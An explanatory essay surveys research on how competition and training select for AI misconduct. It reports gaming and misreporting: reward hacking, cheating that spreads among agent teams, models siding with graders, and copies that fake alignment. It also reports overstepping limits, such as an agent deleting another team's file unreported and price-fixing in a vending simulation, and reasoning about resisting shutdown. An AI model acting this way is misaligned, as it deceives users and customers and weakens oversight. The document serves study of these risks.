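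Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect even if the technology doesn't improve. Suppose people have a fixed number of engineers to restore failed systems. If the number of copies doubles, each gets half as much human help, so its capacity to restore itself rises from a tenth of that help to a fifth. Even with perfect accuracy, the aligned share in the worked case falls from 0.10 to almost nothing. This applies to engineers' time but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

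People may also stop auditing AI, because audits cost money and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, the people who audit gradually disappear. If auditors keep some of the benefit for themselves, auditing can survive, but only once enough people do it to change how AI behaves. Lo and Zhao represent auditing as inherited behaviour that spreads over human generations, which seems much too slow to matter. But firms have the same reason to stop auditing, and they could cut their audit budgets within a year. A government could pay for audits out of taxes.

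### How much alignment is enough

Selection may favour some alignment but too little for people to thrive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies increase human population growth, self-directed copies reduce it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of copies must be aligned for people to thrive, so an aligned share of 0.20 would not be enough.

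The outcome then depends on whether AI can restore itself. If it can't, a shrinking human population can restore fewer copies, so the number of copies falls too and the human population recovers. If AI restores itself well enough to grow without people, it can keep spreading as they decline. Luck can decide between these outcomes when self-restoring AI starts with too little alignment but the human population is still growing. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and different random shocks, alignment reached the required level in 52% of runs. Early shocks helped because they slowed AI down while people were building the capacity to restore it.

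Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of the model's parameters, assuming no self-restoration. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of them without a reward, 10.7% with a reward of 5% of earnings, and 36.4% with a reward of 20%. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Lo and Zhao drew from, so they aren't probabilities of survival. With more frequent shocks, better accuracy, cheaper alignment and a lower requirement, the share was high enough in 99.7% of combinations, even without a reward.

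### Penalties and evasion

People can also restrict AI directly, by refusing to fund or deploy it. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that cuts the growth of any copy that people judge self-directed. In their example there are no shocks or rewards, and people misjudge 10% of copies. Compliant copies serve people at a cost of 10% of their growth. "Display" copies give up 15% to look aligned without being so, and "escape" copies give up 20% to spread where people can't stop them. Relative to an unpenalised self-directed copy, they grow at these rates:

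| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Defiance does better if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, pretending to comply does better, because people wrongly punish some compliant copies, while copies that only pretend to comply always pass.

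Better judgment solves part of this problem. If people misjudged only 2% of copies, compliance would beat display and escape even at a penalty of 100%. But if looking aligned were easier than being aligned, compliance would not win at any penalty. A refund agent may look honest with very little effort by writing warm apologies, so people would first have to make pretence harder.

Alignment that people have enforced may not last once they lose control of copying. Suppose people then help all copies equally, but fully aligned copies multiply 5% less per AI generation than self-directed ones. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8% of its starting level in that time.

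The decline can also be so slow that anyone checking during the first human generation could conclude that the alignment was permanent. In other simulations, people lifted the penalty and stopped giving rewards but kept restoring aligned copies more often. The average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or more throughout that generation, although it was on course to fall to between 0.20 and 0.48.

### The danger of always finishing the task

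*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of model to study an agent that must sometimes choose between its task and a rule. For example, a refund agent might settle a complaint quickly by sharing a customer's details, or take longer and respect a privacy rule. In 80% of generations people reward finishing the task, and in the other 20% they reward following the rule. They judge all copies in a generation by the same standard, and copies that made the unrewarded choice leave no successors.

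A copy that always finishes the task earns a reward 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But a lineage of such copies dies out the first time people reward the rule, on average in the fifth generation. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule. Each copy earns a reward 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage always survives. If successful copies leave two successors each, this lineage grows about sevenfold over eight generations that reward the task and two that reward the rule. A lineage that divides its copies evenly between the task and the rule stays the same size.

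The result depends on copies sharing the same risk. If each retailer judged its own copy separately, always finishing the task would be best. If the same judgment applies to all copies half the time, the best share is 88%. The threat of extinction also seems exaggerated for ordinary software, since a company whose agent breaks a privacy rule usually corrects it and puts it back to work.

The 80/20 lineage breaks the rule most of the time, so it isn't well behaved in any ordinary sense either. It matches what people reward, including the violations they let pass. When people never reward breaking the rule, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it. Brennan and colleagues stress that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

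Many test environments reward only finished tasks, so selection there favours agents that always finish their task. Those agents are the first to die out once rules matter. Brennan and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection helps explain the intrusion at Hugging Face that a reader of Boudry's essay mentioned. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents took part in the intrusion, and the test measured success only by whether an agent captured a target. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

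An agent can also lose good habits. Suppose it has met a situation 100 times among people who never rewarded breaking a rule, and then enters a test environment that always rewards breaking it. If the agent weights all its experience equally, it takes another 100 encounters before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but it is more likely than not to break it at least once within the first 12. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can lose the habit within seven encounters, however long its earlier training lasted.

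### AI that designs its own successors

So far, successors have mostly resembled their predecessors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI that may design something entirely different from itself. People can't control which designs an AI proposes, but they decide how much computing power each design gets to produce its own successors. Harris calls that amount the design's fitness.

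Immediate success then matters less than the quality of later designs. Suppose one AI gets enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only one. Another AI and each of its descendants get enough for two. After ten generations, the first line has 3 members and the second has 1,024.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, since a line of AIs could keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the designs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. These locked copies keep good designs from disappearing by accident.

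The same conditions can preserve deception. Suppose people award computing power by points, and an AI can earn up to eight for real usefulness and up to four for fooling its evaluators. Only an AI that does both as well as possible earns twelve, so evolution ends up maximising both. Harris assumes that the two scores are added together and that the two traits evolve independently. If evaluators caught and penalised lying enough that it lost more points than it earned on average, honesty would score highest, and the same proof would show that evolution favours honesty.

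Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which AIs get computing power. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but AIs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as GenProg did when it deleted the file of correct answers. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety if a single bad AI can cause a catastrophe. The model leaves out cooperation between AIs, borrowing from rival designs, and AIs' responses to what people do.

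*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a small simulation that suggests how closely test scores would have to track true value. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. Even when the correlation between the two is 0.8, about one belief in ten scores well while doing harm, and some of these can spread through the whole population.

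Making the tests better at detecting true value reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs made the models less valuable. Eicher reduced deception without lowering scores only by combining both changes with random variation in the models. Real models don't consist of separate beliefs with fixed values, so the numbers are only illustrative.

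### Training methods and missing measurements

Theorem 1 and the 80/20 result hold for any training method, as long as later copies inherit behavioral tendencies. Both results are about behavior, so they can't establish whether competition gives AI bad goals. An agent counts as aligned here even if it serves people only because it expects a reward.

Training still affects how much alignment puts an AI at a competitive disadvantage. The results about lasting habits depend on how an agent learns and forgets, and Harris's results depend on which successors an AI can design.

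Nobody has measured the quantities that decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that destroy every AI copy except those people restore, so the shock probability is a guess. In the worked case without a reward, the highest possible aligned share would fall from 20% to 2% if shocks came once in 500 generations instead of once in 50. There are also no good figures for how well AI could restore itself, how accurately people reward good conduct or how much alignment hurts an AI's ability to compete.

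The condition for full alignment, *(2s − 1)B ≥ c*, is the easiest to test because it doesn't involve shocks or self-restoration. A retailer could estimate the cost, *c*, by running an honest refund agent and a more ruthless one on similar complaints and comparing the savings. To estimate its auditors' accuracy, *s*, it could have them classify agents already known to be honest or to mislead customers, and count the mistakes.

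## What optimising AI to win does to its conduct

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran something close to this comparison. They trained language models to imitate whatever won over a simulated audience, then measured how much more often the trained models won and how much more often they misled people. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name of the god Moloch for competition in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up.

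### Three simulated markets

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

In training, the model wrote two messages about the same item. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini and each given a different life story, read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other message. In a second procedure, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the thoughts the simulated people had written down. Neither procedure rewarded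 lying as such, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. A share of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Contests won | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
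| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o judged how many of the messages were misleading or harmful, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

| Messages with the fault | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
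| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Both procedures made the models' conduct worse on nearly every measure. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under text feedback even though the posts won more often.

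Relative figures make some of the changes look larger than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but only from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43%. With one pitch for each test product, that is about nine misleading pitches before training and fifteen after, so luck could easily explain the difference. Luck is much less likely to explain the rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49.

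The abstract also pairs some figures from different experiments. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama made that gain under rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained with one method.

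### How much did lying help?

After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches won about 63 more contests per thousand, but only 1.3 more pitches per thousand misrepresented the product. Even if every extra misleading pitch won a contest that an honest one would have lost, these pitches would explain only about 2% of the gain, or about 5% under text feedback. Most of the improvement probably came from livelier writing, or from vague praise that the judge let pass. A seller could have removed the misleading pitches and kept most of the extra sales, so the cost of honesty, *c* in Lo and Zhao's model, looks small here.

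The share of the gain that false posts could explain looks larger for Qwen's social media posts. Per thousand posts, text feedback added 31 false posts and 75 wins, so false posts could explain up to about two fifths of the added wins.

The simulated customers also had no way to punish a lie. In one example, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The customers saw only the two pitches and never received the case, so they couldn't return it or warn anyone. A retailer that trained its model on sales minus returns would select for somewhat different pitches.

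El and Zou checked one result with real people, who compared product descriptions Llama wrote before training with ones it wrote after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the simulated customers' taste in pitches resembled real people's. It doesn't show that people preferred false claims, since only about one in forty of the trained model's pitches was misleading.

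The experiment shows misaligned conduct but doesn't establish that the models have misaligned goals. A model that has learned to write what sells may not have sales as its goal, and El and Zou didn't test whether it would, for example, mislead a customer who asked for neutral advice. Populist rhetoric may not be misaligned conduct if the candidate wants it.

The pressure would exist under other training methods, and even without training, since a retailer could send out two versions of every pitch and keep the one that sells better. But its effect seems to vary, since the same two procedures raised disinformation in Qwen's posts and lowered it in Llama's. Llama started with nearly five times as much disinformation as Qwen, so perhaps the audience liked some embellishment, but less than Llama was already adding.

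### Unrewarded traits that spread anyway

Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading without selling noticeably better. If this wasn't chance, it may be hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it accompanies something that training rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses hitchhiking with the Price equation, which Hendrycks applies to competing AIs. In training, the population is the set of responses a single model might give, and a response "leaves more successors" if training makes it more likely.

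Suppose half of a refund agent's practice replies flatter the customer. The flattering replies solve 60% of complaints and the others solve 50%, but only because the agent is more likely to have checked the customer's order when it flatters them. If each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to their success, flattery rises from 50% of replies to about 55% after one round and 86% after ten. This happens even though the scoring rule doesn't mention flattery and flattery doesn't help solve complaints. Flattery loses its advantage if the agent starts to check orders without flattering customers.

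*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates the effect in a simple system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Training rewarded a hidden measure of quality, but not a separate trait that was correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. So good traits can hitchhike too. If careful agents also tend to be honest, training for care will make honesty more common.

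A related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of training over more kinds of task favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

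To see why, suppose an agent practises 10,000 times. If it practises only on refunds, a trick that works only on refunds can earn points 10,000 times. If the practice covers 100 different jobs equally, a trick that works on one job can earn points only 100 times. But the strategy "work out what the grader wants and supply it" can still earn points all 10,000 times. (A grader is whatever scores the agent's work, usually a program or another model.)

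Doing what the user asked for also works across tasks, as long as graders recognise good work. Training on varied tasks therefore doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honest effort. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes that it can exploit. Competition could make such mistakes more common, because developers whose customers want one agent for many jobs have a commercial reason to train it on many, including some that are hard to grade well.

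### Siding with the grader

Whenever a grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had it the other way round. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The copies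 broke the promise at these rates, each based on about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any invented documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't cause this. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise nine times in ten. A refund agent like this might behave very well wherever it expected an inspector to reward honesty, but we could infer little from that about how it behaves elsewhere.

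Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. Separately, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

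These results come closer to showing misaligned goals than El and Zou's do, because they show something about why a model behaves as it does. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both wanting approval for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other aim, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. The experiments also don't show how the released o3 would behave, since it had safety training that these versions lacked.

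The finding depends more on the training method than El and Zou's does. A model trained only to predict text has never been scored by a grader, and a hand-written pipeline has no beliefs about graders. Even reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo had less of this training or was worse at working out what graders reward. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that developers can use reinforcement learning without getting a reward-seeker.

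### AI running rival businesses

A firm can also take a finished model and tell it to win. Andon Labs ran the vending-machine simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept a customer's $3.50. It also has a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models each manage a machine at the same location. The models can email one another and trade goods, but each is scored on its own final bank balance.

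Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret, and sold chocolate bars at a 75% markup to a rival that was short of stock. The markup is hard bargaining, but price-fixing is illegal between real firms in most countries. The case shows how a capable model may behave when someone tells it to do whatever it takes, since nobody had trained this one on vending machines or selected it for ruthlessness. But a few simulated runs can't show how often such behaviour occurs or whether the model would act the same way with real customers.

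In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published more systematic experiments on simulated price competition, in which simple reinforcement learning programs set prices for rival firms. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They still learned to keep prices high, and to punish a rival's price cut for a while before returning to high prices. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If competing firms would earn $10 million and a monopoly $20 million, firms using these programs would typically earn $17 million to $19 million.

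Sara Fish and colleagues later found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 also reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. GPT-4 learned in a completely different way from Calvano's programs, so this is some of the best evidence that a bad result of AI competition can hold across training methods. The high prices are a harmful system outcome more than misaligned conduct, because each program was earning its owner a profit, as intended. They also came from AI avoiding competition, so stronger competition would have helped the customers.

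### Cheating that spreads among teammates

Agents can pick up bad conduct from each other even without rivalry or further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting each session as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

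Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was missing and the record was empty.

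Cheating then spread through the record. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. One explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Another is that even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that passes.

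After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat had already been recorded as accepted, compared with 20% if the record didn't label it. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen one cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. Among fresh agents who took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

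In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat, 30% were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These agents broke an explicit rule, which is misaligned conduct, but an agent that stops cheating when the problem changes doesn't seem to have acquired a lasting goal. The agents were also teammates, so the experiments don't show what competition does. But bad conduct spread among them within a few rounds, much faster than Hendrycks's argument requires. For it to spread this way among rival firms, their agents would need a way to see each other's methods, such as public code or a shared marketplace.

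The spread of cheating depends on the models' earlier training, not on training during the experiment, when their parameters stayed fixed. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So a model's tendency to copy cheats may vary as much between versions and settings as between developers.

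### Cheating rates in December 2026

If commercial competition reliably made models cheat, the leading models would all cheat often by now. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ranking.

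| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a limit. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

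The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's best models or nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. Tests can also miss cheating, so the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

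Even so, measurement error is unlikely to explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the top and bottom of the list. These models are trained in broadly the same way, so the details of their training must matter a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which fits Boudry's claim that developers train bad conduct out of the next version. Commercial competition hasn't made every leading model cheat often.

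This is evidence about conduct, and a low rate of cheating could come from a model that cares about doing the job properly or from a reward-seeker that recognises a test and expects the grader to punish cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 recognised one of their set-ups as a test and submitted the code it thought the testers wanted to see. Models might also recognise Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, though a model that avoids cheating whenever it thinks it might be in a test would also avoid it much of the time at work.

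### Do buyers choose the models that cheat least?

The most used models are not always the ones that cheat least. ChatGPT is the most popular AI app, and OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates. But Google's Gemini app is also very widely used, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to the highest on the list. App popularity is also a poor guide to which models businesses use as agents. Firms may choose Google's faster, cheaper "Flash" models for large volumes of routine work, so a less popular model could still be handling many refunds.

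Even a perfect match between popularity and honesty wouldn't show that buyers had chosen models for their honesty. They couldn't have consulted Gray Swan's ranking before December, although some would have noticed cheating in their own work. Buyers may want the most capable models, and the companies that make those may also have the most money to spend on safety training. Honest models would then be popular because they were capable, and buyers could switch as soon as a more capable but less honest model came out.

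Buyers care about more than cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, where the ranking was quite different. A bank might reasonably accept a model that cheats somewhat more if it offers better protection against fraudsters.

Much of the cheating in these tests would also hurt the buyer, who pays for software and gets code that only appears to work. Car buyers have more reason to care about crash safety than about exhaust fumes, which mostly harm other people. Similarly, a retailer might drop a coding agent that fakes its test results but keep a sales agent that makes up the claim that a watch case is silicone, because that claim misleads the retailer's customers.

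The published rates make a better test possible. Researchers could compare models of similar price and ability to see whether firms move away from those that cheat more. They would need usage figures for each model from before and after December 2026, and would have to separate jobs where cheating costs the buyer money from jobs where it makes the buyer money.

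## What must be added to get from autonomy to misalignment

Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that companies in the same market can produce autonomous AI that behaves very differently. Predicting misalignment from competition therefore requires an extra premise.

### The inference step by step

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Competition favours AI that acts without human approval.
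2. So autonomous AI will become common.
3. The autonomous AI that becomes common will have bad goals, behave badly or lead to bad outcomes.
4. So misaligned AI will become common.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but steps 1 and 2 don't support step 3. Suppose the number of autonomous refund agents grows from a thousand to a million. If 1% of them mislead customers, the number of misleading agents grows from 10 to 10,000. If none of them do, it stays at zero. Competition explains why there are more agents, but not why 1% of them would mislead customers.

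The conclusion determines how strong step 3 has to be. Suppose a single bad agent could cause a disaster, and each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. The chance that at least one is bad is then 63%. But copies of one model tend to share their faults, so they aren't independent. If all million agents are copies of one model with a one-in-a-million chance of a shared fault, the chance of a disaster is only one in a million.

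Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI treats autonomy and misalignment separately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its premises: by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI that plans; they will have strong incentives to do so; aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some misaligned systems will seek power over people; this power-seeking will grow until humanity is powerless; and that will be a catastrophe. The pressure toward autonomy supports the premise about incentives, while the difficulty of alignment is another premise, with its own evidence.

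Four premises might fill the gap at step 3. They concern the usefulness of power, mistakes in training, races between developers, and selection after people lose control of copying. (The argument that obedient AI can harm people by making institutions need them less relies on a premise about institutions instead.)

### Reasons to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, help achieve many different final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give the example of an AI that wants to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs, and it can't prove anything while switched off. If competition produces many AIs with long-term goals, many of them may have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody asked them to.

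Thorstad divides this idea into three claims, each harder to establish than the last. The first is that power would help agents achieve their goals. The second is that agents will therefore pursue power. The third is that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

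A refund agent would face the same kind of trade-off. Suppose it values each properly settled complaint at 1 point and counts defying its owner as a loss of *L* points. By resisting shutdown, it could settle another 10,000 complaints. It therefore resists only if

*10,000 > L.*

An agent that sets *L* at a million accepts the shutdown, even though staying on would help it settle complaints. An agent that sets *L* at only 50 resists, but it already had the wrong goals, because it cared too little about its owner's authority. An agent can also resist because the left side is enormous. If it wants to settle as many complaints as possible, forever, it might expect to settle a billion, which outweighs even an *L* of a million. Thorstad describes the same two faults in an AI's attitude to human disempowerment, and calls them "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping".

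Limiting the task helps unless *L* is zero. An agent that cares only about today's 300 complaints can never gain more than 300 points by resisting, but if *L* is zero, even a slightly better chance of finishing is a reason to resist. Instrumental convergence can make a fault in an AI's goals much more dangerous, but it doesn't explain how the fault got there. Small faults also needn't lead to a struggle for power. In Thorstad's example, an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to disempower anyone.

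Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument in 2021 by counting goals. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about where it ends up. Of all the ways to assign ten different values to those states, nine in ten rank at least one other state above being switched off, so in this sense most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

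Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of 90 harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains 90 of the 99 states, so most goals favour going there. If a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another way of being switched off, then we can't learn much about what agents will do by counting states. Thorstad also objects that agents don't get their values at random from training. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't merely lucky not to have become a criminal, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

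AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in the idea but thinks people vastly overstate the case that it makes catastrophe the default. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, adds that an agent that disempowers people may even lose options, since it has fewer others to interact with. But Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's negative results assume an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Real AI will get its goals from its makers and its training, so both sides need to know more about what those goals will be.

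What people compete for gives some indication of the goals they would give an AI. Companies want market share and armies want to win, and Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI power-seeking goals. An AI that gains market share because its owner told it to isn't misaligned with its owner, but other people may suffer.

The reasoning about power applies to any system, however it was trained, that has long-term goals and plans well enough to see how resources could help it achieve them. This excludes most hand-written pipelines. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether advanced AI must have such goals.

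Thorstad's objections are strongest against claims about humans losing control, and weaker against claims about small-scale misconduct, such as a refund agent hiding a mistake so that its owner won't replace it. The agent would gain much less from hiding a mistake than from dominating the world, but it may also consider it much less wrong.

### Goals that training gets wrong

Reward misspecification happens when a scoring rule rewards something other than what developers want. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes an AI that was supposed to learn to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its trainers rewarded it based on how high the bottom of the red brick was. It learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom without stacking anything.

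An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its scoring rule is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end instead. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and more varied training doesn't always prevent it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite agents that were meant to find cheese in a maze but learned to head for the upper right corner, even though their trainers had sometimes put the cheese elsewhere. A refund agent trained only on honest complaints might similarly learn to pay anyone who complains.

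A monopolist could also make both mistakes. Competition matters because it affects how long developers spend looking for mistakes and which training methods they use. The mistakes take different forms under different methods.

Reinforcement learning provides the clearest examples, including the late version of o3 that sided with its grader. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem so that it can arise in any learning system. In one case, a language model learned from a few worked examples in its instructions, without reinforcement learning. In those examples, the model had to ask for the values of unknown letters before it could do a sum. When given a sum with no unknown letters, it still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was.

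Text prediction can also go wrong because of the text used for training. Kenton and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* that mistakes in choosing the training data or the training process could lead to deceptive or manipulative language, even in systems that only produce text. Such a system may imitate a dishonest salesman because its training data contained many examples of dishonest selling, even though it was never rewarded for making a sale.

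A hand-written pipeline learns nothing, so it can't learn the wrong goal. Its rules can still be bad. For instance, a rule to automatically pay any claim under $50 will attract fraudsters who claim $49. But a programmer can read and change that rule, which nobody can yet do reliably with a goal inside a neural network.

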